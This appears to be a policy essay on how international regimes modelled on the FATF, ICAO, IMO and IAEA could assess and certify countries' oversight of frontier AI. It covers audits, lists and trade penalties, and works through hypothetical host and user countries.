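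FATF puts pressure on countries through two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline, while the "black list" is for the worst cases. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the grey list in February 2026. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left it on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carried a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the list and was warned about slow reform.

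The FATF cannot fine anyone, but the Treasury notice told American banks to consider its lists when they review their own policies. A bank that has to run more checks on a country's customers may decide they are not worth serving. In its black list, the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar.

FATF members can end up on the grey list too, as Turkey and South Africa did. But in 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, and it never appeared on the grey list or the black list. This was consistent with the FATF's criteria, because the United States did well on much else. An AI list with similar criteria would let a host country without a testing law stay off the list by doing well elsewhere, so lacking that law should be enough by itself for a listing.

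### An AI version, and where it breaks

A divided system for frontier AI might look like this.

| Task | Who does it for money laundering | Who could do it for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The FATF | A club of governments that includes China and some countries that only use AI |
| Checking companies | National supervisors | National regulators, with AI security institutes testing the models |
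| Assessing countries | The FATF, its regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank | One expert panel for countries with a frontier developer, regional teams for the rest, and the IMF for banks |
| Penalising failure | Governments and banks, guided by the lists | Governments and large customers that buy AI services |

The arrangement would separate the assessors from anyone who sells advice or pays for a regulator, whereas the World Bank's weakness was that it combined these roles. The arrangement would also let incident reporting begin before governments agree on testing. But three practical problems would be harder to solve than in finance.

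One problem is protecting secret information. A draft FATF report passes from the assessors to delegates from many governments, who debate it, and then to reviewers who check that its grades are consistent with other countries' grades. Sharing a report on suspicious payments this widely is tolerable, but it would be reckless to do the same with a file explaining how a model helped testers design a pathogen. Assessors could read such files inside the host country and circulate only their conclusions, but then delegates would vote on a grade without seeing the evidence, and a government that disliked the grade could easily dispute it.

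Trager and colleagues describe a partial solution from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses intelligence from its member states. The agency lets only a few staff see the intelligence, makes them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishes leaks. A government can also brief the agency's head in private. The agency keeps the ability to check intelligence itself, since a government may have reasons to mislead it. If several bodies share the work of assessing AI, only one should hold AI files on these terms, because each extra copy could leak.

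Assessors would also be hard to find. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has audited countries since 1999, yet an ICAO (2025) poster lists just 114 auditors and experts, many of them borrowed. In a paper for its member states, ICAO (2025) thanks 31 governments and the EU's aviation safety agency for short-term loans of staff, and says its audits have come to depend more on voluntary contributions. Nearly every country has an aviation authority that could lend an inspector, but few have anyone who can judge a frontier safety evaluation. Nine regional bodies competing for those people would make the shortage worse, so a single pool for the handful of host countries would be better. Elsewhere, someone who understands cyber incidents could do most of the assessment.

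Assessments are also slow. Almost ten months passed between the end of the visit to Austria and the FATF's publication of the report, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Changing the questions is slow too. ICAO announced a new edition of its audit questions in October 2024. ICAO's *USOAP* (2026) explains that most of them applied to audits starting after 1 July 2025, but those on safety management only to audits starting after 1 August 2026. States that have had no audit activity since then still see results based on the old questions.

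To deal with this, the standard could contain only duties that change slowly, such as obtaining test results and keeping an incident log. Technical experts could update the test methods in a separate annex every few months, and assessors would check whether the regulator was using the latest version. If a duty itself needed changing, for example to cover models used only internally, the club would still have to amend the main text.

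### How aviation and shipping audit states

A specialised assessor can reach nearly all of its members. ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The six it had not audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

Auditors examine the state's oversight of aviation, including its laws, pilot licensing, air traffic control and accident investigations. They use a set of questions, 851 in the current edition, covering nine areas. The questions test whether the state has what ICAO calls the critical elements of oversight, such as a law that gives inspectors access to aircraft and company records. ICAO also recommends that states pay inspectors enough to keep them. The same advice would suit an AI regulator competing with developers for staff.

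To get a "satisfactory" on a question, a country must show evidence for every part of it. Otherwise it must submit a plan for fixing the problem, and ICAO closes the finding only after checking proof that the problem is fixed. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. Questions about building aircraft don't apply to countries that build none, and an AI assessor could likewise skip questions about AI developers for countries that have none.

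ICAO's safety report gives an average score of 68.67% at the end of 2024, while its paper for member states gives 67.71%. Here too, states did better on law than on practice, averaging 78% on their basic aviation laws but only 57% on resolving safety problems they had already found. Among states that ICAO audited more than once in the previous decade, scores rose in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15 points on average. Oversight can evidently get worse, so one good audit should not count for long.

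A government can also improve fairly quickly if it tries. Nigeria scored 70% in its 2023 audit and 91% after ICAO checked its corrections in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, even though there are far more flights. ICAO attributes this partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other safety measures. That is reasonable, but nobody can tell from the trend how much the audits contributed.

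ICAO publishes each state's overall level of compliance, but only governments can access its main audit platform. It treats the most dangerous findings separately, as "significant safety concerns". Nine of these were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

States can delay an audit, and ICAO complains that late requests leave it no time to prepare a visit elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2024, states asked to postpone about 30% of the audits in ICAO's separate aviation security programme. A single postponement would be more disruptive for an AI assessor with only two or three important countries to visit.

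The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, runs a similar scheme for shipping. It audits whether states enforce its treaties on ship safety, pollution and crew training. States are responsible for inspecting the ships that fly their flag, and the audits cover this work as well as what states do in their own ports and waters. The IMO reports that it has audited 168 states, or 94% of its members, since the scheme became mandatory in 2016. A second cycle begins in July 2027.

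The rules for that cycle, which the IMO (2025) adopted in December 2025, are less strict with governments than ICAO's. The state under audit must approve the audit team's members. All other member states receive the summary and the final report, but the public sees them only if the state consents before the audit starts. Otherwise, the public sees only a chart of how far the state meets the standard. The state then has up to three years to fix the problems.

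Letting a state approve its auditors would be dangerous in AI, because most of the few qualified people work for governments or companies with a stake in the result. The state could reject candidates until it found a lenient one. A better rule would let it object to only a few candidates and require it to give reasons.

From 2027, states will also send the IMO data between audits, and the IMO will use it to decide which states to visit first and what to look at. ICAO has worked this way since 2013. For frontier AI, the simplest way to keep an assessment from becoming outdated would be for a regulator to send the assessor a short notice about each new model, including how long the testers had with it.

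### What happens to airlines and ships

Neither agency punishes a state that fails. Other governments do so by restricting access to their airports and harbours.

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards. It places countries that comply in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2, according to its *IASA Results Definitions*. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation explained when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019. Mexico, a far bigger aviation market, was in Category 2 from May 2021 until September 2023, and the FAA assessed it again in August 2026, according to LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026).

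The European Union is stricter and can ban all of a country's airlines if that country's authority cannot do its job, as the European Commission explains. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reports that 154 airlines were on the EU's ban list after the June 2026 update. Of these, 126 were listed because of weak national oversight in 16 countries, and another 22 were Russian.

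Kyrgyzstan shows how long a ban can last. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped it resolve a significant safety concern. But the EU did not take the last Kyrgyz airlines off its list until June 2026, after 20 years of progress (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). The EU may have had good reasons to wait, but a poor country with a bad AI grade would want to know in advance exactly what it had to do to get a better one.

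Trager and colleagues explain that ports can detain ships from a state that does not meet important IMO standards, or refuse them entry. Ships from other countries may also face delays and costly inspections after calling at that state's ports.

China also takes part in the aviation system and recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Both main AI hosts are therefore used to making access for foreign pilots and airlines conditional on an international standard.

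### An organisation that certifies countries

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would combine audits like ICAO's with these market penalties. Two of them worked for Microsoft, although their report does not represent their employers' views.

The organisation would certify two things about a country: that its law contains the international standards, and that its regulator can reliably enforce them. The authors suggest grading outcomes, as the FATF does. They also sketch a standard under which the country would have to license three kinds of activity:

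- Developing and releasing a frontier model. The developer would tell the regulator about the data, hardware and training method beforehand, and the company or an outside tester would evaluate the risks.
- Running a company that trains such models. The company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
- Operating a large data centre, with perhaps more than 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

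For models, the authors gave an example threshold of 10^24 calculations during training. That threshold would now cover many models well behind the frontier, but the authors expected regulators to keep adjusting it.

A small state that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would impose any penalties itself. The organisation might be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board would include countries with and without frontier developers and could reserve seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA's board does.

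Participating states would enforce the standard with import bans and export controls. If a country lost its certificate, they could no longer import its models, or goods that depended on those models, and would stop sending it advanced chips, models and other AI inputs.

To get certified, a country would have to put these bans into its own law. Governments normally prefer to let others bear the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but here a government that wanted to spare A would have to change its own law and risk its certificate. The paper acknowledges that the bargain is fragile. If one large market left, others might follow, because staying would mean giving up trade that the leaver still had.

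### Could the bans work?

Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands or a ship when it docks, but an AI model can arrive over the internet, and a customs officer looking at a car part cannot tell which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is hard to control and that export rules would have to evolve. Regulators could realistically stop a large company from selling access to an uncertified model, because it has offices, contracts and bank accounts in its main markets. The rule for goods further down the supply chain would be close to unenforceable, and governments should probably drop it. A sales ban would also do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

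The force of a threat to restrict exports depends on which country fails the assessment. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the threat would be serious for nearly every country except the United States. Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies essential machines for making them, could in theory withhold something American developers need. Neither is likely to do so just because the United States lacks a testing law, since both depend heavily on it for their security.

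The paper still makes a good argument for using trade. It cites research on international treaties, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. That may be because such agreements attract governments that already intend to comply, but experience with the EU's airline bans also supports using trade. A ban on sales might work well against a medium-sized country that wanted to attract developers by promising light regulation.

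Keeping secrets would still be difficult even though the organisation would not inspect developers in advanced countries. Its experts would need to understand the latest methods to write good standards, and they might take that knowledge back to their own countries. The authors suggest that the organisation could sometimes accept a standard from a government without hearing the technical reasons. Other members would then have to trust that the standard was not designed to hurt their companies, which would be hard for China and the United States. The authors acknowledge that procedures would only partly solve this.

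They also allow for a group of friendly governments to begin among themselves and admit others later. This would be faster but would have less legitimacy with the countries outside the group.

The authors wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. The first AI safety summit met in Britain in November 2023, but no such organisation followed. In 2025 Harack, Trager and several new co-authors published *Verification for International AI Governance*, about how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, went further with a draft treaty. It would limit the computing power used for training and require large collections of AI chips to be monitored.

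Governments have shown less interest. The United States opposes new AI oversight bodies, and it would be very unlikely to seek certification from China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization if that body offered it.

### Why nuclear inspections are a different task

The IAEA, which people often suggest as a model for AI, sends experts to review national nuclear safety regulators when a government asks. These reviews are much closer to what frontier AI needs than the agency's better-known inspections, which check that a state has not diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. Inspectors visit the facilities that the state has declared, measure the material and compare it with the records, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anybody has moved it. An AI country assessor would have to judge whether a law is adequate and a regulator competent, which no instrument can measure. Under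 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the duty to accept these inspections falls on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI scheme would have to start with the most powerful states. Inspections would become a better model if governments agreed to limit training, because chips and data centres, like plutonium, are physical.

### The test case under both designs

In the divided system, the expert panel would visit country A, read the test files there and give two grades. A would be non-compliant on the law, which covers the duty to require testing. It might earn "substantial" on results if the files showed that the testers had found real problems and the developer had fixed them before release. A would find it harder to call these two grades unfair than a single bad one. A would then have three years to pass a law.

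If A did nothing, the club would have to put it on a list. The FATF decides by consensus, and an AI club that did the same would let A or a close ally block the listing. The club could avoid this by automatically listing any country that missed its deadline, unless the members agreed to an exception. A would probably oppose that rule during drafting, which is the best time to learn whether A is serious.

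Country B, which only uses the models, would deal with several bodies at once. A regional team would check its incident law and log, the IMF would ask about its banks, and the World Bank might be funding the office that answered them both. B should have to fill in only one questionnaire. A bigger danger than repeated paperwork is that the IMF would hear about a fault in a bank and the regional team about one in a hospital, and nobody would realise that the same model from Country A had caused both. To catch such cases, all the assessors would need to be able to search a single register of incidents.

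With the new organisation, A would fail to get a certificate because its law does not contain the standard. Members would then have to stop importing A's models. B's hospitals use those models to read X-rays, so B would have to either switch off systems that its doctors rely on or keep them and lose its own certificate for breaking the import rule. The import ban could therefore hurt B more than A, whose developer would lose only a small customer.

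If A lost its certificate, members could do what the FAA does with Category 2 countries, letting existing services continue and refusing only new ones. They would also have to allow security fixes, or B would be stuck with software that attackers knew how to break. B's hospitals could then keep the models they already had while A's legislature debated a testing law, but A's developer could not sell them the next model until the law passed.
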